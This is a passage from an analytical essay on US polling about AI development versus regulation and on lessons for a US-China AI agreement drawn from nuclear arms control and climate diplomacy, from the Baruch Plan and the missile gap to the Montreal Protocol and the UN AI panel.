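A political poll comes closer to measuring that effect. In May 2024 the polling firm McLaughlin & Associates, working with former Republican House speaker Newt Gingrich's company Gingrich360, questioned 2,000 registered voters for America's New Majority Project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024). It asked whether they preferred policies that let Americans develop AI "as quickly as possible" or policies that "put limits on its development", and they chose limits by 66% to 19%.

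The pollsters next told people that slowing down could make China and its Communist Party the world leader in AI, and asked which was the greater risk to Americans' safety. Forty-three percent said China leading in AI, and 36% said rapid American development. When the pollsters then asked how far people trusted the Communist Party to keep an agreement limiting AI, 74% said not at all. When they finally repeated the opening question, support for speed had risen to 33% and support for limits had fallen to 50%.

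Older people's views changed most. Support for rapid development rose from 14% to 30% among baby boomers and their elders, but only from 34% to 35% among Generation Z, the youngest group. The poll had no comparison group that answered twice without the China questions in between, so some of the change may come from people guessing what the pollster wanted. It is also unclear whether the change lasted a week. The poll's sponsor, America's New Majority Project, advised readers that the threat of Chinese leadership "can soften support for restrictions", though it acknowledged that rapid development was still a minority position.

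### Wanting to lead and wanting rules

In spring 2025 the research organization RAND surveyed 2,000 Americans, funding the work from its own income and philanthropic gifts. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% rated the importance of the United States being "the world leader in AI development and use" at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10, and 37% rated it 10. On the same scale, 72% also rated their concern about China becoming the leader at 6 or more. RAND concluded that the public agreed with the White House that AI was a "must-win" contest.

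A June 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, mostly agrees with RAND's, although its headline figure is much lower. Pew asked 3,488 adults how important it was "for the U.S. to be the world's leader in developing artificial intelligence". According to *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% said extremely or very important and another 34% said somewhat important. The total, 77%, is a little above RAND's figure, but Pew's headline left out the people who answered "somewhat important".

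Both questions asked about leadership without mentioning a tradeoff, so the answers don't show what people would give up for it. A 2025 Gallup survey, conducted with Eric Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project, asked about both leadership and the tradeoff. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Yet 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", while 9% preferred speed. Most people evidently want an American lead but wouldn't give up the rules to get it.

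*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. The polling firm Change Research conducted the survey in April 2026. Swartz only paraphrases the question, so it is hard to judge how much the wording contributed to this result. In an earlier Change Research survey, a majority also supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's progress.

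Semafor reported a similar finding in March 2026 from a survey for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations whose members fear that AI will take their work. In *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, Jones (2026) writes that AI guardrails and copyright protection were both more popular than the view that America must lead China in technology. This is weaker evidence than a forced choice, because someone can support guardrails and still think that beating China matters more.

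### How the wording changes the answer

Other pollsters made people choose, and caution's lead in their results ranges from modest to overwhelming. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December 2025 Fox News poll. Napolitan News Service (2026) polled voters the following March. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for slower and more careful AI development, published its results in *AI Toplines* (2026).

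| Poll | Choice offered | For speed or leadership | For caution or rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Develop AI as quickly as possible, or keep safety rules and go more slowly | 9% | 80% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China, or develop AI carefully to manage risks | about 20% | about 80% |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | Which is the bigger risk: strict rules that might let countries like China lead, or limited regulation | 33% | 43% |
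| AIPI, June 2026 | Help American companies develop AI quickly, or review advanced models before release | 19% | 69% |

Fox News mentioned China and still found four to one for caution, so mentioning China does not alone explain the differences. Napolitan asked about "strict" rules and tied them directly to Chinese leadership, and 23% said they were not sure. AIPI's question leaned the other way, toward caution, by naming cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks as the risks that a safety review would look for. An advocacy group can usually improve its result with a few such words, but caution came out ahead in all four polls.

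AIPI also found that a security argument can persuade people to support controls on companies. Asked about their main goal, 71% of respondents chose keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and "maintaining America's strategic advantage", while 17% chose giving developers the freedom to innovate. Someone in the 71% might support export controls, mandatory security standards or both.

Most polls assume that there is a race. American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank that wants to ban sales of advanced AI chips to China, let people reject the idea. In its YouGov survey of 1,000 people in May 2026, 32% thought winning the AI race was very important and 18% somewhat important. A quarter said AI is not a race because "everyone benefits from technological progress". (The think tank's summary puts the first two groups at 54%, but the figures in its chart add up to 50%.) Support for winning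 was well below the 77% in Pew's survey a month later, which asked about leadership and gave no option to reject the race. Some people may have chosen the "not a race" answer because they liked the idea of shared benefits.

Americans don't agree on who is ahead, either. In Pew's survey, 36% thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, and a third were unsure. In May, Napolitan News Service had found voters almost evenly split, 33% for China and 32% for the United States. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) describes a poll by the British firm Public First in which just over half of Americans called the United States the dominant AI power. "Dominant" may make people think of rich companies and famous products, while "more advanced" is a harder technical question. Some pollsters supply an answer to it in the question itself. The *National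 Tracking Poll* (2025) from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) began one question by stating that China's latest models were on a par with America's. It then offered two worried answers and one unworried one, and 77% chose a worried one.

### Support for an agreement

Polls on international cooperation also give mixed results. AIPI found 55% to 26% support for shared safety standards in response to a question that included the objection that China would carry on "developing AI without restrictions". In a May 2026 Fox News poll, 51% wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation and 49% wanted it to act independently. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports that six in ten Democrats favoured coordination and six in ten Republicans opposed it.

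Republicans were much more supportive of an agreement when the question described Trump as winning it. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 77% of 750 Republican voters supported a deal in which the president would sit across the table from China and "force them to agree to American rules". The question also promised that the deal would stop terrorists from using AI to build biological weapons and would let America set the global standard. No real negotiation could promise all that, so the result is better evidence of how to sell an agreement to Republicans than of what they would accept.

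In summer 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation showed 1,202 adults arguments for and against a treaty banning weapons that choose and fire on targets without a human decision. One opposing argument, which included the warning that countries outside the treaty or cheating on it would gain an advantage, was convincing to 60%, according to the program's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Even so, 74% favoured the treaty, including 75% of Republicans. The proposal included inspections by a UN agency, which may have reassured people who did not trust other governments. A treaty on one kind of weapon is also a much smaller commitment than a joint limit on AI development.

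### From opinion to policy

Poll respondents don't have to live with the consequences of their answers. The pollsters asked these questions without telling respondents how much slower AI would develop under the rules, how far ahead China might get or how likely a catastrophe was. The large "not sure" shares suggest that many people also have no firm view. RAND noted that DeepSeek's app had topped American download charts while most Americans said they were worried about Chinese leadership in AI.

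The influence may also run from politicians to voters. In Pew's survey, 54% of Republicans thought American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats. A single survey cannot show whether Republicans support Trump because they already held that view or whether they hold it because he keeps repeating it.

We also can't predict what a government will do from a large majority in a poll. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, 77% of voters said that regulating AI was extremely or very urgent. Three days after the poll ended, Trump postponed his AI order. Public opinion may have helped persuade him to return to the order in June, but the officials and companies that had supported it from the start may also have influenced him.

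## What nuclear arms control shows about rivals and restraint

Both sides of the argument about AI cite the Cold War. Leopold Aschenbrenner sees the American and Soviet arms cuts of the 1980s as a poor model for AGI. *Cold War to Code War*, an essay by ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on AI, cites the missile treaties of the 1970s as evidence that even bitter rivals can cooperate when their survival is at stake. Both readings have some support. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on any control of nuclear weapons. Starting in 1963, they signed a series of treaties and kept some much better than others.

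### The Baruch Plan

When the Second World War ended, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and some of its officials wanted to put them under the United Nations. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) trace the idea from the first memos to the final vote in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. Consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote the most detailed version, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946. They assumed inspections alone would not be enough, so they proposed a UN authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. It would put its plants in several countries so no one country would hold them all if the system broke down. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages.

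President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the UN's Atomic Energy Commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). The original report had relied more on openness than immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch added swift penalties for violators and removed the Security Council veto in atomic matters, so Moscow could not have blocked those penalties. He also wanted a survey of Soviet uranium before the United States gave anything up. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, its uranium reserves and the secrecy of its research, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

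Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Every country would destroy its atomic bombs within three months, and the veto would stay. Only the United States had any bombs. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was understood as a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. Stalin committed to building a Soviet bomb after Hiroshima and opposed admitting foreign inspectors. Many American officials thought their monopoly gave them power over Moscow and expected it to last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart beside an American automobile. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that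 other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

Even with goodwill, the 1946 negotiations might have failed, because any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have shown it where to bomb the Soviet programme. The case weakens the argument that a large American lead in AI would bring China to negotiate. In 1946 the country that was behind refused terms that would have kept it there, and the country that was ahead saw little reason to offer better ones. However, this is one case, and Stalin was an unusually suspicious negotiating partner. Zaidi and Dafoe also draw a more hopeful lesson from it. Within a year of Hiroshima, a proposal that would normally have looked naive had become official American policy, because the war and the bomb had widened the range of ideas that politicians would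 consider.

The UN commission closed in 1952, and the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957. Signore Galilei's blog essay *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that people who want to control superintelligence should likewise prefer partial, targeted measures to a single world monopoly.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. American officials began to fear that Soviet missiles could destroy the American bomber force on the ground and leave too little to retaliate with. The estimates of Soviet strength then shrank for four years:

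| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs expected or believed to exist |
|---|---|
| November 1957 | 500 by the end of 1962, or by the end of 1961 in a crash programme |
| 1958 | 100 in 1960, and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 175 to 270 by mid-1961 (Army and Navy: 50) |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers already in place (Air Force: about 50) |

The journalist Fred Kaplan told a panel recorded in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* that the Soviet Union actually had four intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in 1961. A secret American estimate from October 1963, since published by the State Department, likewise listed only four launchers for the first type of Soviet ICBM, all in one place.

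Kaplan traced the number 500 to an estimate of Soviet bombers, in a book chapter reprinted with declassified CIA files in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. At a Moscow air show in 1955, American attachés counted 28 long-range bombers, and Air Force analysts assumed that twice as many existed. The analysts calculated from the factory's floor space and a guess at its working hours that the Soviet Union could have about 500 by the early 1960s, roughly the number they thought it would need to attack the United States. CIA economists then noticed from the planes' tail numbers that the factory was building bombers in batches of five instead of ten, so the estimate was about double what it should have been. The Air Force gave up the bomber estimate but kept the figure of 500 and applied it to missiles.

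A footnote in the 1958 estimate, which the State Department later published as *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, says the figures of 100 and 500 were "selected arbitrarily" to illustrate what Soviet industry could do. They were not predictions of how many missiles Moscow would build. But the document was top secret, so outsiders who heard the numbers through leaks could not read the footnote.

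Several groups gained from the error. High estimates of Soviet missile strength helped the Air Force justify a larger budget, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, made much lower estimates. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet tests. Symington, who was preparing to run for president, took the charge to the CIA's director in 1958. An investigation found no evidence for it, and the count of ICBM tests stayed at six. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1958 and again in 1960. The error also helped the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who hoped to hide how few ICBMs his country had and announced in 1959 that it was mass-producing them.

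But the error did not depend on anyone lying. CIA analysts had no missile budget to protect, yet they were slow to accept low estimates of the Soviet force because they were sure that Moscow wanted to be able to strike first. The historian Timothy Naftali told the same panel that Soviet records show Khrushchev feared an American attack. In late 1959 Khrushchev chose to put more money into consumer goods. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but made better estimates because they started from different assumptions. Even in September 1961, in the estimate that the State Department published as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the Air Force's intelligence chief cited Moscow's aggressive foreign policy as a sign that it had more missiles. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), a draft talking paper, conceded that the estimates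 contributed to the crisis but denied that they caused it, a conclusion in the CIA's own interest.

Better observation ended the myth of the missile gap. The first successful American spy satellite, in August 1960, returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights. Day's *Of myths and missiles* dates definitive proof that there was no gap to late 1961, when satellites had covered enough of Siberia to rule out hidden missile bases. By then the United States had started or sped up about a dozen weapons programmes. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, later told President Kennedy that the myth had done "great harm to the nation".

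People who doubt that China is racing to superintelligence can reasonably cite the missile gap. Analysts inferred what the Soviet Union was building from what they assumed it wanted, and their employers benefited from the conclusion. Still, the Soviet Union was seriously developing ICBMs, and the 1963 estimate projected that it would have more than 200 launchers by mid-1964. Khrushchev also exaggerated his strength, whereas Chinese officials say little about AGI, so Americans could now underestimate China's efforts. Estimates based on chips and data centres are less likely to be too high or too low than estimates based on a rival's supposed aims.

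### Scientists who argued for limits

AI researchers who sign open letters have predecessors in the Manhattan Project. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met President Roosevelt in 1944 to argue for international control and left believing the meeting had gone well. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the meeting mainly convinced Roosevelt that Bohr might be a security risk. In June 1945 a committee of scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place. The Franck Report warned that a surprise attack on a city would set off an arms race and spoil the chance of an agreement. Oppenheimer and three other scientific advisers replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and the United States bombed Hiroshima eight weeks after the report.

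Scientists had more influence in 1946, when their prestige helped win support for the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. But Congress was also debating whether the military or civilians should run atomic energy in the United States, and that fight took up much of the scientists' attention.

Starting in 1957, scientists from both blocs met regularly at the Pugwash conferences. They attended as private individuals, but some had access to their governments' leaders. The main obstacle to a ban on nuclear tests was that underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes, so Washington wanted inspectors on Soviet soil. In 1962 American and Soviet scientists at Pugwash proposed sealed, automatic earthquake detectors as a partial substitute for inspections. That December Khrushchev offered to accept three such stations and two or three inspections a year. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections,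 and the two governments never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed in 1963 banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each country could detect from a distance, but allowed them underground. Both countries carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

Pugwash also helped to spread the idea behind the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. From 1964, American scientists argued at its meetings that missile defences would lead the other side to build more missiles to get through them. Soviet leaders at first found this absurd, and Premier Alexei Kosygin was still arguing for missile defences when he met President Johnson in 1967. Five years later the Soviet Union agreed to limit each country to two defended sites.

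The political scientist Matthew Evangelista credits these contacts with helping to change Soviet policy on both issues, especially when Soviet scientists had direct access to the leadership. The historian Lawrence Wittner credits the test ban more to public protest against radioactive fallout. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also frightened both leaders, and by 1972 Moscow wanted to stop an American defence system that might have outdone its own. The scientists probably contributed most by working out proposals that politicians could use once they had other reasons to want a treaty.

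### Cheating and inspection

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development and stockpiling of germ weapons but provided for no inspections. President Nixon had already ended the American programme. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its own programme to tens of thousands of employees, hiding much of the work in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug and vaccine organization. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible for the deaths. Some Soviet participants later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too, and without inspections the Americans had no good way to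 show that they weren't.

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors watched the destruction of missiles, made visits at short notice, and kept a permanent post outside a missile factory in each country. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

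Countries can sometimes verify a treaty without inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on their own satellites to check the ABM Treaty, and in 1983 the Americans spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. Soviet leaders denied for years that it was a violation, then admitted it in 1989 and agreed to take the radar down. A radar the size of a large building is hard to hide, but a germ-weapons laboratory can look just like a vaccine plant. AI resembles both, because satellites can find a big data centre but cannot show what its computers are doing.

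The treaties also show that what countries can count affects which weapons they build. The 1972 agreements limited missile launchers but not warheads, so the United States and the Soviet Union put more warheads on each missile. A limit on the size of AI training runs could similarly push developers toward methods that need less computing power.

### Where AI differs from warheads

Zaidi and Dafoe, who study the nuclear case for its lessons, list many reasons to distrust the comparison. Governments owned the early nuclear programmes, while private companies build most AI. The economic value of atomic energy was uncertain in 1946, but AI is already an important industry, which makes restraint expensive. A country with enough warheads to survive an attack and retaliate gains little from building more, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. AI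 has also never destroyed a city, as nuclear weapons have. Finally, a thief can copy a trained model in hours, while a country that steals a bomb design still needs the uranium.

In the Perry World House collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that ordinary arms control would fail for AI. Nuclear work needs special facilities that serve few other purposes, so inspectors can watch those and leave the rest of the economy alone. But military and civilian AI are often identical and run on the same machines, so inspectors checking a limit would have to see a country's military and commercial secrets, which few governments would allow. Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of states and companies that would require military AI to be recognizably different from civilian AI, for instance through distinct hardware or watermarks. Companies might join to keep access to government contracts. However,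 a government that wanted to cheat could run a military system on ordinary civilian chips.

These differences are serious, but some are not new. Uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb, so the 1946 report proposed controlling the raw material. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 adopted a milder version of the idea, and international inspectors now check civilian nuclear plants around the world. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors visit private factories that make ingredients for both pesticides and nerve gas. Syria used sarin after joining that treaty, but the treaty has led governments to destroy tens of thousands of tonnes of weapons. Governments might be able to control advanced chips as they do uranium, because few companies can make them and the largest models need them in great numbers. Zaidi and Dafoe add that today's great powers know more about each other than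 Washington and Moscow did in 1946, and that their interests are less opposed.

The comparison therefore supports narrow agreements more than broad ones. Governments could limit something they can count or see, such as very large training runs, more easily than AI research as a whole. The biggest problem is still that models are easy to copy, so a limit on building dangerous ones does little once someone has released one.

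Ferguson uses the Cold War to argue for an AI arms-control agreement between the United States and China. Ferguson writes that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had nearly caught up, but that China should want them now because it is behind and vulnerable to attack. The history does not support this very well, because the Soviet Union was also behind and vulnerable in 1946, and Stalin responded by building a bomb as fast as possible. The INF Treaty is a better precedent for the view that pressure makes rivals negotiate. Soviet negotiators walked out when American missiles arrived in Europe in 1983, then returned and agreed to scrap their own. But Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in between and wanted to spend less on weapons, so the American missiles were not the only reason for the agreement.

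Ferguson also proposes that the two countries work together to keep others from getting the most powerful models, as the nuclear powers tried to do with nuclear weapons from the late 1960s. Washington and Moscow disagreed about much else, but both wanted to limit the number of nuclear states. Beijing would have to change its policy sharply, because Chinese companies have won users abroad by publishing their models' weights.

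### If the first to arrive wins outright

Nuclear treaties rested on the fact that neither superpower could win a nuclear war, because a country that attacked first would still suffer retaliation. An essay from the Lowy Institute argues that AGI would end that stalemate. If the first country to deploy AGI could defeat its rival at once, the rival could not retaliate, and each government would have a reason to launch an unsafe system first. Because a catastrophe would harm everyone while only the winner would benefit from success, both governments would race even if they knew the danger was high. The essay calls this the "suicide region" and concludes that deterrence cannot prevent it.

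This is a strong objection to treating AGI like the bomb, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is that a government would rather run a high risk of extinction than lose. In models of racing, the result changes a lot if that is false. The second is that the winner's advantage would be total. James Fearon doubts this, arguing that an attacker could never rehearse disarming a nuclear power, while the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep its command systems off computer networks.

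Karl Mueller, who also contributed to the Perry World House collection, points out that even a mistaken fear of being disarmed could lead a government to attack a rival's AI projects. Mueller suggests that the rival could protect its projects, threaten retaliation, or reassure the fearful government, for instance by sharing technology. Threats would work least well against sabotage, because the victim might not know whom to punish.

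The closest historical case is the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949. Several generals, and for a time the philosopher Bertrand Russell, wanted to threaten or attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. Truman did neither, partly because the public was tired of war. The monopoly gave Washington less power than it had hoped. Secretary of State James Byrnes began to pursue international control of atomic energy in late 1945 after finding that the bomb did not help in negotiations with Moscow. As late as 1947 the United States had fewer than 20 bombs, so a superintelligence might give its owner a much larger advantage than the bomb gave Washington. Still, even that small stockpile led Stalin to speed up the Soviet bomb program.

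## What climate diplomacy shows about rivals and shared risks

Each Cold War superpower feared the other's nuclear weapons, whereas each country's emissions warm the planet for everyone, including the country that produced them. Many people who want an agreement on AI think its risks are more like those of climate change. If people lose control of an advanced AI system, or a terrorist uses a leaked model to make a pathogen, it hardly matters which country built the system.

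Climate negotiators also fear that their side will pay while the other doesn't. Suppose, using invented numbers, that cutting emissions costs a country 10 and prevents damage worth 30 worldwide, 6 of it in that country. A country that cuts alone ends up 4 worse off. If two such countries both cut, each pays 10 and avoids damage worth 12. Each wants the other to cut, but does better by not cutting, whatever the other does.

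The United States and China matter most in both climate and AI. Together they produce a little over 40% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions and have about nine-tenths of the most powerful AI computing capacity. An agreement between them could therefore cover much more of AI than of emissions.

### How the ozone treaty made joining pay

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required developed countries to halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs by 1998. Developing countries that used small amounts of CFCs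 got ten extra years to comply.

The United States had an unusually easy choice. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would be worth far more to Americans than it cost, even if no other country made cuts, mostly because fewer people would die of skin cancer. American industries had said they had no acceptable alternatives, but in 1986 the chemical company DuPont announced that substitutes could be on sale in volume within five years, given the right incentives. OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) reports that later case studies found many industries had switched faster or more cheaply than anyone had predicted.

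The Montreal Protocol's negotiators used trade to draw in other countries. They restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty and counted each member's consumption as production plus imports minus exports. From 1993, members could no longer subtract exports to non-members. A country that made 100 tonnes and sold 30 to a non-member then had to report consumption of 100 tonnes instead of 70, so exporters had a reason to persuade their customers to join.

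China and India at first refused to join the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to phase out CFCs. Developed countries consumed 88% of the world's CFCs in 1987, and the two governments thought the countries that had caused the problem should pay to fix it. Their refusal could have wrecked the treaty, because they had 35% of the world's population and fast-growing demand for refrigerators. A Chinese official acknowledged that Chinese people would suffer most if the ozone layer broke down, but said the call for modernization was "so irresistible" that China would keep making the chemicals.

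In 1990 the richer members agreed to create a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs, and to transfer substitute technology to them. They set the fund at $160 million for three years, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined, which both did. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, concludes that money and technology, backed by the threat of trade sanctions, mattered most to both countries. In the example above, a fund that paid 3 of the cost and a trade penalty of 2 for staying out would make joining the better choice, whatever the other country did.

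Some proposals for AI borrow the trade rule. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes one under which countries seeking certification would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. The nearest equivalent of the fund would be access to advanced chips. The United States already withholds many of these from China but has not offered to supply them in return for limits on AI, so China faces the penalty with no agreement it could join to end it. The United States has good reason to be reluctant, because advanced chips, unlike new refrigerants, might strengthen China's military.

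Pfluger doubts that the ozone treaty can serve as a template, since few problems involve such clear and affordable payments. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also credits the treaty's success to scientific consensus and available substitutes. AI companies have no harmless substitute for a dangerous product. The five largest American spenders on AI expect to invest several hundred billion dollars a year, whereas American sales of CFCs in 1987 were worth a little over $500 million.

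### The Senate's condition

In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. Governments were about to negotiate binding limits on greenhouse gases in Kyoto, Japan, and had already agreed to exempt developing countries. The senators opposed signing any treaty that limited American emissions without also limiting those of developing countries over the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy.

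The Kyoto Protocol set no binding emissions limits for China or India. President Clinton's administration signed it but never asked the Senate to ratify it, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001, objecting that it exempted the two countries. His objection was an early version of the argument that the United States should not bind itself because China will not.

The senators were right that emissions in developing countries would matter. China became the largest emitter of carbon dioxide in about 2006 and now emits more than twice as much as the United States. But in 1997 the United States emitted roughly seven times as much carbon dioxide per person as China, and Beijing wanted rich countries to move first, as they had on ozone. Limits on American emissions would not have prevented most of the future growth, but the American refusal to accept them gave China no reason to limit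 that growth either.

Opponents of climate rules kept citing China even after it made a commitment. When Beijing promised in 2014 to stop its emissions from growing by around 2030, Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, said that the deal required the Chinese "to do nothing at all for 16 years". He had a point, because many analysts expected China's emissions to peak at about that time anyway. A demand that China act too can be a real offer or a way of refusing, and asking what Chinese commitment would be enough helps to tell which. Lobbyists who cite China as a reason to oppose AI rules have seldom said what commitment would satisfy them.

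### Two pledges in Beijing

After months of secret talks, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced their climate targets together in Beijing on 12 November 2014. The United States would cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 26 to 28% below their 2005 level by 2025. China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030, and the country would get about 20% of its energy from non-fossil sources by then. Neither government could enforce the other's target.

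The announcement gave each leader an answer to critics who said that the other country was doing nothing. It also gave other countries a model for the Paris Agreement of December 2015, under which nearly every government sets its own target, reports on its progress and is supposed to offer a stronger target every five years. The targets themselves are not legally binding, so Obama could join without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs. The two countries formally joined on the same day in September 2016.

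The United States joined the Paris Agreement by presidential action, without a Senate vote, which also made it easy to leave. Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that he would withdraw, and the exit took effect in November 2020. Joe Biden rejoined within weeks of taking office. Trump ordered another withdrawal on the first day of his second term, and it took effect in January 2026. If a president made an AI agreement alone, a successor could leave it just as easily.

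China stayed in the Paris Agreement both times the United States withdrew. In September 2020, weeks before the first American exit took effect, Xi promised that China would reach carbon neutrality before 2060, though China also kept building coal power stations. He had reasons that did not depend on Washington, including smog, China's reliance on imported oil and its growing clean-energy industry. One government's departure therefore does not necessarily end the other's restraint. But neither government thought that burning more coal would soon let its rival dominate it, whereas many supporters of an AI race fear that a rival with more advanced AI could do so.

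### The idea of an IPCC for AI

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988 by two UN bodies, assesses published research without doing its own. Governments help choose its questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries, while scientists remain responsible for the evidence. Because governments have approved the wording, they find it hard to dismiss later. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* notes that this process has drawbacks, since each cycle of reports takes six or seven years and approval has become harder as climate politics has become more bitter.

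Canada and France took their proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence to the 2019 summit of the G7, a group of rich democracies. *A multilevel framework for AI governance* (2023) describes the panel as an attempt to follow the IPCC's example. The first Trump administration objected that it could slow American companies. In 2020 the United States joined a renamed version, the Global Partnership on AI, which did not include China. Michael Kratsios, then the government's chief technology officer, presented it as a way to counter China.

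The closest AI counterpart to the IPCC so far is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), published by Bengio's research institute, Mila, says that the IPCC inspired the report and that 30 countries nominated experts. The US Commerce Department appeared in the first edition. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists China among the countries that nominated advisers, but not the United States. Bengio said that American officials commented on earlier drafts and then declined to back the final version.

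Washington did not explain its decision. The report gives no policy advice, so that can hardly have been the reason. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may adopt rules that don't work, while governments that wait for proof may act too late. Although the American government did not take part, American scientists remained heavily involved, and the industry reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The Chinese government took part, but no company from mainland China was among the reviewers.

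The reports have had some influence in both countries. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 forum where unnamed participants said that the reports' categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk now appear in Chinese AI law, and that California's law on AI incidents draws on the reports. It is harder to tell whether the reports have changed anyone's mind about superintelligence in Washington or Beijing.

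### Washington and Beijing at the UN

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, including two Americans and two Chinese. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted yes. AP (2026) reported that an American diplomat said Washington would "not cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), the Chinese representative asked the panel to treat capacity-building (help for countries that lack AI skills and equipment) as a core issue.

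Unlike the IPCC, the panel reports every year, and governments do not approve its text. Without their approval, its findings could be more candid but also easier for governments to ignore. Four of its members work mainly for large American technology companies. Bengio chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa, and its first report, published in July 2026, warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's abilities. As Mila explained, the panel makes no policy recommendations and leaves out military AI, so it does not assess the uses of AI that Washington and Beijing most fear from each other.

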